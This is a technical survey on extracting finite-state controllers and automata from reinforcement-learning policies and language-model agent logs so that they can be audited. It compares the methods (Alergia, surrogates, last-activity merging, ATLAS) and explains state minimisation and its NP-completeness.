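The researchers tried three ways of handling the "don't know" entries. The *exact* version keeps a pointer to the simple fallback strategy that Storm uses when it stops exploring. The *random* version chooses each action with the frequency it has in the controller's specified entries for the same observation, so an action that appears in 70% of them is chosen with probability 0.7. The *minimising* version treats the entries as "don't care" and merges as many states as it can.

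More than 80% of the resulting controllers had fewer than ten states, and more than half had fewer than four. In most cases learning took well under a second. For the hallway2 benchmark, Storm's strategy had 4,517 states, while the exact controller had 16 and took 15 seconds in total to compute. But learning exceeded its one-hour limit on 6 of the 34 models. Size alone does not explain these failures, since one of the six strategies had only 871 states.

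The exact version should achieve the same value as Storm's strategy, and it did in every case except stand-tiger-95, where the results list 50.38 for Storm's strategy and 20.41 for the controller meant to reproduce it. Each output is therefore worth checking, even when the method comes with a proof. The state count of the exact controllers also leaves out the fallback strategies they point to, so they are less self-contained than their size suggests.

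### Imitating a log

Lexpop, the framework presented in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, builds a controller from a recurrent network's recorded behaviour, treating the network as a black box. It first trains the network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator, which takes about 23 minutes. It then records just over a million steps of observations and actions, builds a controller from them by one of two methods, and uses Storm to compute the controller's exact value in the POMDP.

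The older one is Alergia, an algorithm from 1994. It arranges the log as a tree in which each node is a history and each branch is what happened next, with a count of how often it did. Every node starts as a separate state. Alergia then compares pairs of nodes and merges a pair if their recorded futures are statistically compatible.

Suppose that on a request after history A the agent refunded $f_1$ times out of $n_1$, and after history B it refunded $f_2$ times out of $n_2$. The usual test allows a merge if

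$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1} - \frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strict the test is. If the test allows it, Alergia repeats the comparison on the nodes that follow A and B, and on the nodes after those. A single significant difference anywhere below blocks the merge.

With 50 requests after each history and $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.38. If the agent refunded 45 times after A and 30 times after B, the difference is 0.30, so the test allows the merge, although a gap that large would rarely be chance. Lexpop instead uses a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both histories had the same refund rate. The statistic is 12, well above the usual cutoff of 3.84, so the two histories stay separate. The chi-squared test distinguishes states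 better but produces slightly larger controllers.

If the network behaves like a finite controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the log grows. With a log of fixed size it may not, and it tends to err by merging states that should be separate. Alergia merges two states unless it finds a significant difference between them in the data, so a history that appears only a few times in the log tends to be merged with a more frequent one. For example, if the agent refunded five times out of five after A and three times out of five after B, the chi-squared statistic is only 2.5, which is too low to block the merge. An agent that issues refunds in response to a rare phrase would probably get an ordinary two-state summary.

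Lexpop's newer method trains a second network, called a surrogate, whose memory is by construction one of $N$ states. The user chooses $N$. At each step the surrogate computes a score for every possible next state, and the finished controller draws one state at random according to the scores. A random draw has no gradient to train on, so during training the surrogate uses a smooth substitute,

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p + g}{\tau}\right),$$

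where $p$ is the list of scores, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a high temperature $y$ is a blend of several states, and as training lowers the temperature it comes close to a single one. The surrogate learns to predict the recorded actions. Reading off the controller is then mechanical: for each memory state and observation, one runs the surrogate for a single step and writes down its probabilities for the action and the next state.

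This gives more direct control over size than rounding does. Rounding one more number triples the number of possible states, while $N$ can increase by one at a time. The surrogate has no convergence guarantee, but in the experiments it usually did at least as well as Alergia.

### How much the controllers lost

The Lexpop experiments compare the network's score with the controller's, which the earlier work of Carr and colleagues did not do. The table gives averages over the middle half of ten runs, and higher is better throughout. The network's score comes from simulation, while the controllers' scores are exact.

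| Benchmark | States in the model | Network | Alergia controller (memory states) | Surrogate controller (3 memory states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
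| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

On network-5-10-8, the surrogate controller performs about 1% worse than the recurrent network, and the Alergia controller about 10% worse. Extraction took two to eight minutes. Larger controllers take longer to verify, up to six times as long for Alergia's.

On these tasks, three memory states are enough to score nearly as well as the network, but this shows agreement in task results only. It doesn't show that the networks themselves have three states, because three was the limit the researchers set and every surrogate controller in the table reached it.

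The researchers don't report how often the controller and the network choose the same action. The controllers also imitate a policy that differs slightly from the one that was trained. During training, the simulator replaced illegal actions with random legal ones, but for the extraction log the researchers removed illegal actions from the network's choices, which slightly changed its performance.

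### When the summary outperforms its source

A summary can score higher than the strategy it came from, as happened repeatedly when Bork and colleagues filled in the "don't know" entries themselves. Each cell below gives the score, with the number of states in brackets.

| Benchmark | Storm's strategy | Exact | Random | Minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| problem-storm-extended (cost) | 3009 (64) | 3009 (61) | 98 (62) | 98 (1) |
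| maze-alex (cost) | 8.77 (29) | 8.77 (16) | 22.2 (16) | 7.09 (8) |
| grid-avoid-4-0 (probability of success) | 0.80 (10) | 0.80 (5) | 0.93 (6) | 0.71 (3) |
| hallway2 (reward) | 0.05 (4,517) | 0.05 (16) | 0.16 (17) | 0.06 (12) |
| network (reward) | 160.09 (19) | 160.09 (5) | 157.92 (6) | 76.96 (4) |
| rocks-12 (cost) | 38 (9) | 38 (2) | 38 (2) | infinite (1) |

The improvements arise because Storm's fallback strategies are crude, and the pattern in the rest of the controller is sometimes a better guide. On problem-storm-extended, a benchmark designed to be hard for Storm, a single-state controller cuts the cost from 3009 to 98. Guessing from the pattern can also go badly wrong, as on rocks-12, where the minimising version's cost is infinite. Someone who needs a working controller can try all the versions in a few seconds, have the model checker score them, and keep the best.

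If a summary is meant to describe a strategy, scoring better than that strategy is a flaw, because any real difference in score, up or down, proves that the two act differently on some possible history. The one-state controller for problem-storm-extended omits the most important fact about Storm's strategy, that it incurs about 2,900 units of unnecessary cost. An auditor who read only that summary would wrongly approve Storm's strategy.

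A faithful summary of a poor strategy should perform equally poorly. On rocks-16, Lexpop's network scored −48.17, far below the −36.91 of a conventional solver, and the surrogate controller scored −48.70. The close scores of the network and surrogate suggest that the surrogate describes the network faithfully, but they don't prove it. An auditor working from a table with gaps should use the exact version, or leave the "don't know" entries visibly open.

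### Signs of a failed extraction

**The number of states keeps growing.** With L*, each round of counterexamples adds states. If the count is still climbing after many rounds, the agent may have a very large or infinite number of classes, as the refund agent does when its verifications accumulate without limit. With Alergia, more data can also add states. Its statistical test can't distinguish refund rates of 90% and 80% with 50 requests each, but it easily can with 5,000 each. The extra states may then reflect differences too small to matter. It helps to plot the number of states against the amount of data and to look at what the newest states separate.

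More states should also make the controller's choice of actions less random. Carr and colleagues found this when the network had plenty of training data, but with little data, controllers with more memory chose more randomly. If action probabilities become more uniform as memory grows, the network probably hasn't learned what to do in those situations, and a finer summary will only record its arbitrary choices in more detail.

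A surrogate with a fixed number of states can't show when the network's strategy comes to need more, so one has to watch the gap between their scores. Lexpop also handles families of POMDPs, where one controller must cope with the worst member. In a family of 7,056 obstacle courses called avoid-large, the gap widened as the network improved. When the researchers removed the memory limit by letting the surrogate store continuous values, its score matched the network's again. The surrogate could therefore learn the strategy, and the memory limit had caused the gap. The same experiment would be useful in an audit, because it distinguishes an agent that needs more states from a surrogate that was trained badly.

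**Errors build up over long runs.** Unlike a single wrong action, a wrong memory update can spoil every later step. The damage depends on whether the memory recovers. If the refund summary misses a verification, its memory matches the agent's again after the next refund. But if an agent locks an account for good after a fraud warning and the summary misses the warning, the summary stays wrong until the session ends. If each step carries a 1% chance of an error that is never corrected, the summary still matches the agent in 90% of sessions after ten steps, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. An average error rate measured on short sessions hides this. A better test feeds the summary and the agent the same observations and plots their agreement by step number, in sessions at least as long as the ones the audit is about. A downward slope points to faulty memory updates.

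**Some states are hard to name.** A state in a rounded network has a label such as (−1, 0, 1), and a reader has to work out its meaning from the histories that lead to it. This is easy for U and V. If no short description fits, the state may combine histories that the rounding merged by accident, or it may be part of a situation that the extraction split up. One can test a proposed name by writing it down, using it to predict the controller's state in new sessions, and counting the wrong predictions.

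A controller with only three memory states can still have a table too large to read. Lexpop uses large layers in the surrogate so that it can decide as much as possible from the current observation and use memory only where necessary. The evade-n17 benchmark has about 158,000 different observations, so the full table of its three-state controller has about 474,000 cells, compared with six in the refund table.

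## Summarising a language-model agent from its logs

A language-model agent reads and writes free text, so someone has to define a finite list of its observations and actions. Most auditors can't see the agent's hidden state, and the millions of queries that L* can require would cost too much. Auditors usually have logs of messages, tool calls (requests by the agent to run a named function, such as a database lookup) and tool results.

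### From logs to a machine

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect runs, ideally from the same mix of tasks and users that the audit is about.
2. Give each message and tool call one label from a small alphabet.
3. Arrange the labelled runs as a tree in which each node is a history, and merge nodes into states by some criterion.
4. Count how often each label follows each state, and turn the counts into frequencies.

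Suppose the log contains two runs of the refund agent: *request, ask, verified, reply, request, refund* and *other, reply, request, ask*. If the criterion merges all histories that end in the same label, the three histories ending in *request* become one state. Two of them continue with *ask* and one with *refund*, so the estimated probability of a refund after a request is 1/3.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) adds one to every count to avoid probabilities of zero. With six labels, the estimated probability of *refund* becomes 2/9, and that of one request directly following another, which never happened, becomes 1/9. This helps with prediction, but an auditor should undo it before checking a rule. Otherwise the machine gives every violation a positive probability, even if the agent has never committed one.

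Unlike a controller, a machine built from a log describes the agent and its environment together, because it represents the customer's messages and the agent's actions as steps of one process. If the shop attracts more dishonest customers, the machine's frequencies will change even if the agent stays the same.

### Choosing the alphabet

Cho and colleagues label each message with fixed rules. If the message contains a tool call, its label is the name of the function. If not, the rules check for an action tag or a command in a code block. If there is neither, the label combines the sender's role with the type of content, as in "assistant:text". The same log always gets the same labels, but the rules discard a lot of information. A refund of $5 and a refund of $5,000 get the same label, and "assistant:text" covers both a greeting and a false promise that the money is on its way.

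*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) has a language model choose the labels instead. The model can take a message's meaning into account, but it can also mislabel a message, and a second attempt may produce a different alphabet. People can also write the mapping by hand. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a layer that watches an agent's raw input and output and converts it into formal events, each corresponding to a transition. *ATLAS* classifies that abstraction as manual. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also defines its states with hand-written conditions.

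The labels should be fine enough to check the rule under audit. If the shop forbids refunds above $100 without approval, the alphabet needs separate labels for refunds above and below $100, and one for approval. An auditor should also label a sample of messages by hand and report how often the automatic labels agree, because labelling errors affect every later step.

Replay fitness, the usual measure of how well a machine fits a log, doesn't help in choosing the alphabet. It is the share of a run's steps for which the machine has a transition, averaged over runs. If the machine lacks only the last step of a fifty-step run, that run scores 0.98. Coarser labels make a high score easier to reach, because two labels that followed each other in the original log still do so after merging. Cho and colleagues tried several levels of detail on SWE-agent, a collection of 2,000 runs in which a coding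 agent tries to fix software bugs. Fitness was 0.999 with 18 labels and 1.000 with two labels that record only who sent each message.

### Why a log does not identify the machine

Even with a perfect alphabet, observed runs do not in general determine the machine that produced them. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967 for learning from positive examples alone, where the learner sees sequences the machine produced but none that it can't produce. Cho and colleagues cite the theorem as a limit on their method.

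A simple family of machines shows why. For each $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, machine $k$ gives between 1 and $k$ replies per run, and one further machine has no limit. A learner sees runs from one of these machines, one at a time, and names a machine after each run. It succeeds if it eventually names the right machine and never changes its answer again.

Suppose a learner succeeds on every machine that has a limit. We give it runs with one reply until it names machine 1, which it must eventually do because machine 1 could have produced all of them. Then we give it runs with two replies until it names machine 2, then runs with three, and so on. The whole sequence contains runs of every length, so it is a valid log of the machine without a limit. But the learner changes its answer infinitely often, so it fails on that machine, and therefore no learner can succeed on the entire family.

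A log contains no examples of what the agent would never do, so a learner has to guess which unlogged sequences are possible. A summary that permits almost none of them, or all of them, is useless. Cho and colleagues ran two classic algorithms, RPNI and EDSM, on the SWE-agent log alone, although both normally rely on negative examples. RPNI merged very little before its two-minute limit and returned a model with 59,510 states and a replay fitness of 0.646 on new runs. EDSM merged everything into one state that permits any sequence, with a fitness of 1.000.

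Gold's theorem allows the runs to arrive in any order. If they are random draws from a fixed process, their frequencies give some evidence about what is missing, which is why Alergia can converge on the right machine as the log grows. With a finite log, though, an agent that never breaks a rule will probably look the same as one that breaks it once in a million runs.

### Merging by the last activity

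Cho and colleagues merge two histories whenever their last labels are the same. In the run *user, search, edit, search, execute*, the two histories that end in *search* become one state, and the path from *search* to *edit* and back becomes a loop. Finally, they delete every transition that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

They applied this method to twelve public datasets, building each machine from 80% of the runs and testing it on the other 20%. The machines had 7 to 43 states and a replay fitness of at least 0.997 on the test runs. Building one took about a tenth of a second or less in the cases they timed. The table shows nine of the datasets. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

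| Dataset | Runs | Labels | States | States with Alergia | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 35 | 0.80 |
| WebArena (websites) | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 149 | 0.90 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 45 | 0.89 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 31 | 0.77 |
| ATBench (safety) | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 0.89 |
| tau2-bench airline | 800 | 17 | 18 | 23 | 0.86 |
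| tau2-bench retail | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 25 | 0.78 |
| tau2-bench telecom | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 75 | 0.94 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone apps) | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 24 | – |

In every row the number of states is the number of labels plus one. The paper proves this as a theorem, and the proof is immediate because there is one state for each possible last label and one for the start. The count therefore depends only on the number of labels and doesn't measure how simple the agent's strategy is. An agent that called tools at random would also get 25 states from 24 labels. The agent that repeats each bit after 30 steps needs over a billion memory states, but this method gives it five when the labels are the two bits it can read and the two it can write. Cho and colleagues conclude that language-model agents "admit compact structural abstractions", but this method would produce a compact summary of any agent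 with a short list of labels.

The machines rejected at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, so they record real local order, but they record nothing else. As a predictor of the next step, each machine is equivalent to a table of how often one label follows another. On SWE-agent, a longer memory predicts better. Knowing the previous label reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 2.16 bits to 1.06, and knowing the previous two reduces it to 0.80.

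Deleting single transitions is harmless for prediction but bad for an audit. If the agent broke a rule only once in 1,600 runs, the method may remove that step, and the average fitness would hardly change.

### Two refund agents with one machine

Last-activity merging can produce the same machine for an agent that follows a rule and one that breaks it. This can happen with the refund agent, which has two memory states, and an agent with no memory that flips a coin on each request to choose between *ask* and *refund*. The second agent regularly refunds customers without verification.

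Both logs use six labels, so both machines have seven states. The transitions are also the same in both:

| State (last label) | What can follow |
|---|---|
| start, ask, reply, refund | request, other, verified |
| request | ask, refund |
| other | reply |
| verified | reply |

The last label doesn't show which memory state the rule-keeping agent is in, so the merge combines its verified and unverified states. A model checker would find a path in this machine from the start through *request* to *refund* without verification, and would report a violation for both agents.

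Adding frequencies doesn't necessarily help. Suppose requests and verifications are equally common and each message is independent of the ones before it. In long sessions, the rule-keeping agent is in its verified state half the time, so it refunds half of all requests, as does the coin-flipping agent. The two machines then have the same transition probabilities, although one in three of the coin-flipper's refunds breaks the rule.

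Merging by the last two labels would separate this pair, because the rule-keeping agent never grants a request that comes directly after a refund. But a longer window multiplies the states, up to 576 for pairs of 24 labels, and an agent may depend on something older than any fixed window. Alergia instead merges histories by what follows them, so with enough data it can keep a state for "verified some time ago". Cho and colleagues treat Alergia's extra states as a drawback, since it produces 149 on WebArena instead of 25. Some of those states may be statistical noise, but others may represent the agent's memory of earlier events, which an auditor would want to find.

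An auditor can also add the missing fact to the alphabet by tracking the rule through each run and using separate labels for refunds with and without a valid verification. The two agents then get different machines. However, anyone who can add these labels can search the log for refunds labelled as lacking a valid verification, without building a machine.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) includes a test that can detect this kind of lost memory. Its tool, TraceToChain, describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. It groups similar steps into clusters, choosing the number of clusters by how well separated they are, and makes each cluster a state. Because a state again holds no record of earlier steps, the tool compares this one-step chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two. It rejects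 the one-step chain if the longer memory improves the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameters. The tool also checks the chain's predicted distribution of times to success against the times in the log.

In simulations with known two-step memory, the memory test rejected the one-step chain in all 15 sets of runs, while the check on success times, which compares only aggregate results, rejected none. Applied to the refund labels, the memory test should reject the one-step chain for the rule-keeping agent and accept it for the coin-flipper. The test can also miss longer memory. The 30-step delay agent would pass it on random input, where the last two labels don't help predict the next output. Tran-Truong and Le validated the tool on runs generated from known chains and leave raw runs of real agents to future work.

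### How many runs are enough

Cho and colleagues give a bound on the number of runs needed to see every transition. Let the true machine have $r$ transitions, each of which appears in a run with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The chance that $N$ independent runs all miss a particular transition is at most $(1-p_{\min})^N \le e^{-Np_{\min}}$, so the chance that they miss at least one of the $r$ transitions is at most $r\,e^{-Np_{\min}}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

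$$N \ge \frac{\ln(r/\delta)}{p_{\min}}.$$

For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that gives 693 runs.

The bound's weakness is that the auditor has to assume $p_{\min}$. If the agent makes an unverified refund in one run out of 10,000, then 693 runs will miss it 93% of the time, and the bound for $p_{\min} = 0.0001$ is about 69,000 runs. In the SWE-agent log, rare commands kept adding new states until about run 1,200, so some transitions probably occur in fewer than 1% of runs, which would make 0.01 too high a value for $p_{\min}$. Replay fitness had already reached 0.99 after 240 runs, so it depends little on rare behaviour.

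The proof also treats a transition as found after one sighting, but the method deletes most transitions seen only once. Seeing each of the 51 transitions in at least two runs takes about 925 runs instead of 693. The runs must also be independent, and Cho and colleagues found that dependence between runs raises the number needed by about 11% on average.

The bound guarantees a complete list of which label can follow which. As the two refund agents show, that list can still leave out whether the agent keeps the rule.

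### What predicts failure

The machine contributes little to the strong AUROC of 0.94 on tau2-bench telecom. Replay fitness alone predicts failure no better than chance, because failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones. The classifier uses measurements for each state, such as how often a run visits it, how long the messages are and how many errors occur, together with scores for how surprising the run's steps are. Since a state is the last label, most of these are statistics about labels. For example, the error rate in the edit state is the error rate of edit messages, which anyone can compute from the labelled log.

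A comparison on SWE-agent supports this. On held-out runs, features taken only from the label sequence, without a state machine, gave an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.813 for features attached to states. That small advantage may come from the message lengths and error rates, which the label sequence lacks.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that flags likely failures during a run, using two rules about how much the agent repeats itself. On SWE-agent it caught 95.5% of the failures, on average about a third of the way through the run, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged did fail. But 84.3% of all runs in that dataset fail, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a slightly higher F1 score, which combines the two percentages (0.914 against 0.904), as the paper acknowledges.

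### One machine for four models

Cho and colleagues built one machine from the runs of four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same tasks in tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The machine replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts around a model shape the structure of its behaviour more than the model does.

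Software determines much of what the machine records. A tool result has to follow a tool call, and a customer has to answer before the conversation can continue. Machines built from a single model's runs also share a core of 80–92% of their transitions.

The perfect score is poor evidence for the claim, however. A machine built from four logs contains every transition in them except those deleted as too rare, so it would replay all four almost perfectly even if they came from agents with opposite strategies. EDSM's one-state machine, which describes nothing about strategy, also scores 1.000 on each of these datasets.

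A fairer test builds a machine from one model's runs and replays another model's runs on it. Average fitness then falls to 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, compared with 0.999 to 1.000 when the runs come from the same model. The models are therefore similar but not identical, even at this coarse level. Their failures differ more, since a failure predictor trained on one model reached an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the others.

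The same datasets provide direct evidence that the summary is too coarse. When Cho and colleagues built separate machines for successful and failed runs on tau2-bench, the two had identical structure. If the method can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones, its failure to distinguish GPT-4.1 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence that the two models behave alike. On SWE-agent, the machine for successful runs had 9 states and the one for failed runs had 25. But that log has about five times as many failed runs as successful ones, and the extra states come from rare kinds of tool output, so part of the difference may reflect the larger sample.

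The two readings are compatible. Last-activity merging leaves mostly the order of turns and tool calls, which the surrounding software largely determines. The data don't support the further claim that the four models follow the same strategy. A useful control would be an agent that picks at random among the tools available at each point. If its machine looked much like those of the four models, the shared structure would clearly come from the software. Running the same models with different tools and prompts would also help, by showing whether the structure changes with them.

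### Letting a language model choose the labels

ATLAS combines labels chosen by a language model with Alergia, so unlike last-activity merging, it can in principle recover memory that isn't visible in the last label. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried it on a penetration-testing agent, a program that looks for security weaknesses in computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 test machines, with at most 20 steps per run.

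A language model labels the runs in three stages. It first reads all the runs on a test machine and proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results. It then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it rereads each run and gives every step a pair of labels, one for the action and one for the result. Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain whose states carry these pairs.

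In the final stage the model receives the whole run at once, so its label for an early step may depend on how the run ended. The result labels include a judgement of how useful information was, and some information may be labelled useful only because the agent later used it. A path in the chain from "useful discovery" to "success" would then partly reflect hindsight in the labels. Labelling each step using only the run up to that point could avoid this.

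There is also little data. One of the chains has 57 states, but 20 runs of at most 20 steps give at most 400 steps, an average of about seven per state. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues infer from one chain that the agent succeeds immediately in 30% of cases after a certain discovery. Even if all 20 runs reached that point, six successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 54%.

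Lopez-Miguel and colleagues test whether the chain helps a weaker model do the same job. Two small models attempted each test machine five times, for a total of 60 attempts with each kind of help. The paper doesn't measure faithfulness, for example by replaying held-out runs or comparing the chain's predictions with the agent's actions, and it leaves methods of validation to further work.

| Help given to the small model | Successes, ministral-8b | Successes, ministral-14b |
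|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Most common path to success | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Short strategy in words | 5 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Detailed guide in words | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| One suggestion per step | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

In the last row, a program follows the chain during the attempt and suggests the next action at each step. This helped both models far more than giving them a plan at the start, probably because small models lose track of where they are in a plan. Some of the improvement may not come from the chain, since the program also supplies stored commands, warns of dead ends and stops the model from repeating itself. The experiment did not test those aids without the chain.

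The gain shows that the chain contains usable knowledge about the task, but it is even weaker evidence about the original agent than agreement in task results, because it measures a different agent's score. A chain that listed one working method for each test machine might help the small models just as much, even if the original agent hardly ever used those methods.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also shrink their chains to make them readable. For one test machine, they cut the chain from 57 states to 7 by removing the loops and keeping only the shortest paths to success. The smaller diagram shows how the agent succeeds but omits everything it did in unsuccessful runs, so an auditor looking for harmful behaviour would need the original chain.

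## Reducing a summary to the fewest states

Minimising a summary means looking for the machine with the fewest states that still meets a stated faithfulness requirement. Deleting loops and failed runs, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did, also makes a machine smaller, but it does so by removing some of the machine's behaviour. Extracted summaries can often be minimised because extraction can split one situation into several states. Rounding a network's memory does this whenever two hidden states get different labels although the network acts the same in both.

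### When every entry is specified

A summary is easy to reduce when it is a deterministic machine with an output and a next state for every combination of memory state and observation. Suppose an extraction from the refund agent returned four states, because the network also stores whether the last message was *other*. The last message was *other* in U1 and V1, but not in U0 and V0.

| Memory state | request | other | verified |
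|---|---|---|---|
| U0 (start) | ask, stay in U0 | reply, go to U1 | reply, go to V0 |
| U1 | ask, go to U0 | reply, stay in U1 | reply, go to V0 |
| V0 | refund, go to U0 | reply, go to V1 | reply, stay in V0 |
| V1 | refund, go to U0 | reply, stay in V1 | reply, go to V0 |

Partition refinement minimises such a machine in four steps:

1. Delete every state that no sequence of observations can reach.
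2. Put two states in the same group if they have the same output for every observation.
3. Split a group if, on some observation, its members lead to different groups.
4. Repeat the splitting until nothing changes, then turn each group into one state.

Grouping the states in the table above by output gives {U0, U1} and {V0, V1}. U0 and U1 lead to the same states on every observation, and so do V0 and V1. Neither group splits, so the result is the two-state refund controller.

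Splitting matters for the agent whose verifications accumulate up to a maximum of two. The agent refunds the next request in both state 1 and state 2, so these states start in the same group, while state 0 starts in its own. But a request moves the agent from state 1 to state 0, and from state 2 to state 1. States 0 and 1 are in different groups, so the algorithm separates states 1 and 2, and the machine keeps all three states.

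The algorithm separates two states only if they act differently after some continuation. When it stops, the states in each group have the same outputs and lead to the same groups on every observation, so they act the same after every continuation. The groups therefore correspond to the classes of the Myhill-Nerode criterion, and the smallest machine is unique up to the names of its states.

With $n$ states and $k$ observations, this simple version runs for at most $n$ rounds and reads $nk$ entries in each, so it takes polynomial time. John Hopcroft's faster version, from 1971, takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for a fixed set of observations. For a million states and ten observations, that is roughly 200 million steps, which take seconds to run.

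### A request that nobody made

Summaries built from logs usually have unspecified entries, which make reducing the number of states a different problem. Suppose no customer in the shop's logs made a request before the session's first verification. The extraction then returns a start state H for sessions with no verification so far, and the table has one blank cell, for a request in H.

| Memory state | request | other | verified |
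|---|---|---|---|
| H (start) | never seen | reply, stay in H | reply, go to V |
| U | ask, stay in U | reply, stay in U | reply, go to V |
| V | refund, go to U | reply, stay in V | reply, stay in V |

Two states are compatible if they act the same on every continuation for which both have specified actions. H is compatible with U because both reply to *other* and to *verified*, and nothing in H conflicts with U's response to a request. H is compatible with V for the same reason. But U and V are incompatible because one asks and the other refunds.

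At least two states are therefore necessary, and two different merges reach that minimum. Merging H with U gives the ordinary refund controller, which asks for proof if a session opens with a request. Merging H with V gives a controller that pays out at once to a customer nobody has verified. The two machines have the same table and differ only in the start state. Both reproduce every session in the log, but only the first keeps the shop's rule. A minimiser that counts states could return either, since they are the same size.

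### Which blanks an auditor may fill

Whether the choice matters depends on why the cell is blank. If the shop's website hides the refund form until the customer has passed the check, no request can arrive in H. Both machines then agree with the agent on all possible histories, and the auditor may use either. But if customers in the log just happened to verify first, an early request is possible, and nobody knows how the agent would handle it. Merging H with V could then lead the auditor to fail a sound agent, and merging H with U could lead the auditor to pass a faulty one.

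An entry may be filled freely if it cannot occur, but not if it was merely unobserved. Bork and colleagues make this distinction with their "don't care" and "don't know" entries, but their minimising version deliberately ignores it.

An auditor who can run the agent should send it the missing request, since one query fills in the entry. Otherwise, the auditor can treat "unknown" as an output that leads to an extra state in which everything is unknown. The table then has no blanks, so partition refinement applies and quickly gives a unique answer. H, U and V stay separate, which makes four states with the extra one. Marking unobserved entries as unknown is therefore both accurate and quick to compute, and the hard problem arises only for entries that cannot occur.

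*Minimum-State Sequential Circuits for a Restricted Class of Incompletely Specified Flow Tables* (1962) considers tables whose blank entries all come from a restriction on how the inputs can change. It gives more efficient procedures for minimizing the number of states in these tables than the general ones, which at the time required too much enumeration for a computer.

Which inputs an agent can receive often depends on another component, such as the website that passes messages to it. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy machines* (2021) treats this arrangement as a pair of machines, a head that produces messages and a tail that reads them, and looks for the smallest tail that leaves the pair's behaviour unchanged. An older exact method, due to Kim and Newborn, first turns the head's restrictions into a machine with blanks that can be exponentially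 larger than the head. The 2021 algorithm avoids that step. One can check a proposed smaller tail in polynomial time by connecting it to the head and comparing the result with the original pair. An auditor with a reliable model of the website could therefore check someone else's reduced summary efficiently, however they found it.

### Why minimisation becomes a covering problem

Blanks make minimisation hard because compatibility doesn't sort states into classes. For example, H is compatible with both U and V, but U and V are not compatible with each other.

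Numerical tolerances cause the same problem. If an auditor merges states whose refund rates differ by less than four percentage points, a state with a rate of 93% can merge with one at 90% or one at 96%, but the 90% and 96% states can't merge with each other. A method that merges one pair at a time can then produce different machines depending on which pair it merges first.

Minimisation now means choosing a collection of groups, as few as possible, that meets these conditions:

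- Every state belongs to at least one group.
- Any two states in the same group are compatible.
- For every group and observation, some single group contains all the specified next states of the group's members.

The last condition, called closure, keeps the reduced machine deterministic. If the same observation takes state P to H and state Q to V, merging P and Q requires a group that contains both H and V.

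Groups may overlap, which can save states. Suppose the machine with H, U and V has four more states, A1, A2, B1 and B2. Whatever the next message, A1 leads to U, A2 and B1 lead to H, and B2 leads to V. A1 and A2 have the same outputs, as do B1 and B2, but differences in output keep each pair from merging with the other pair or with H, U or V. If the auditor writes *ask* in H's blank cell, H merges with U and A1 merges with A2, but B1 and B2 stay separate, which leaves five states. Writing *refund* instead merges H with V and B1 with B2, which also leaves five. With the overlapping groups {U, H} and {H, V}, both pairs merge and four states are enough. However, H no longer has a single answer to an early request, because the reduced machine answers *ask* after A2 and *refund* after B1. This is harmless when the request cannot occur, but it would confuse someone reading the summary to learn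 what the agent does.

Pfleeger (1973) proved in *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines* that deciding whether $k$ states are enough is NP-complete. (The abstract uses an early name, "polynomial complete".) The theorem holds for both techniques in the example, filling the blanks and splitting a state between groups, so using only the simpler one doesn't make the problem easy.

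A proposed collection of groups is easy to check against the conditions, so the problem is in NP. Finding one is hard because map colouring can be converted into this problem. Given a map, we build a machine with one state per country and one observation per border. On the observation for the border between France and Spain, the France state outputs 0, the Spain state outputs 1, and every other state has a blank. A start state leads to each country on a separate observation, always with the same output. Two country states are incompatible exactly when the countries share a border, so a group of mergeable country states is a set of countries that can have the same colour. The start state is compatible with every other state and can join any group. The machine therefore reduces to three states exactly when three colours are enough for the map, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem.

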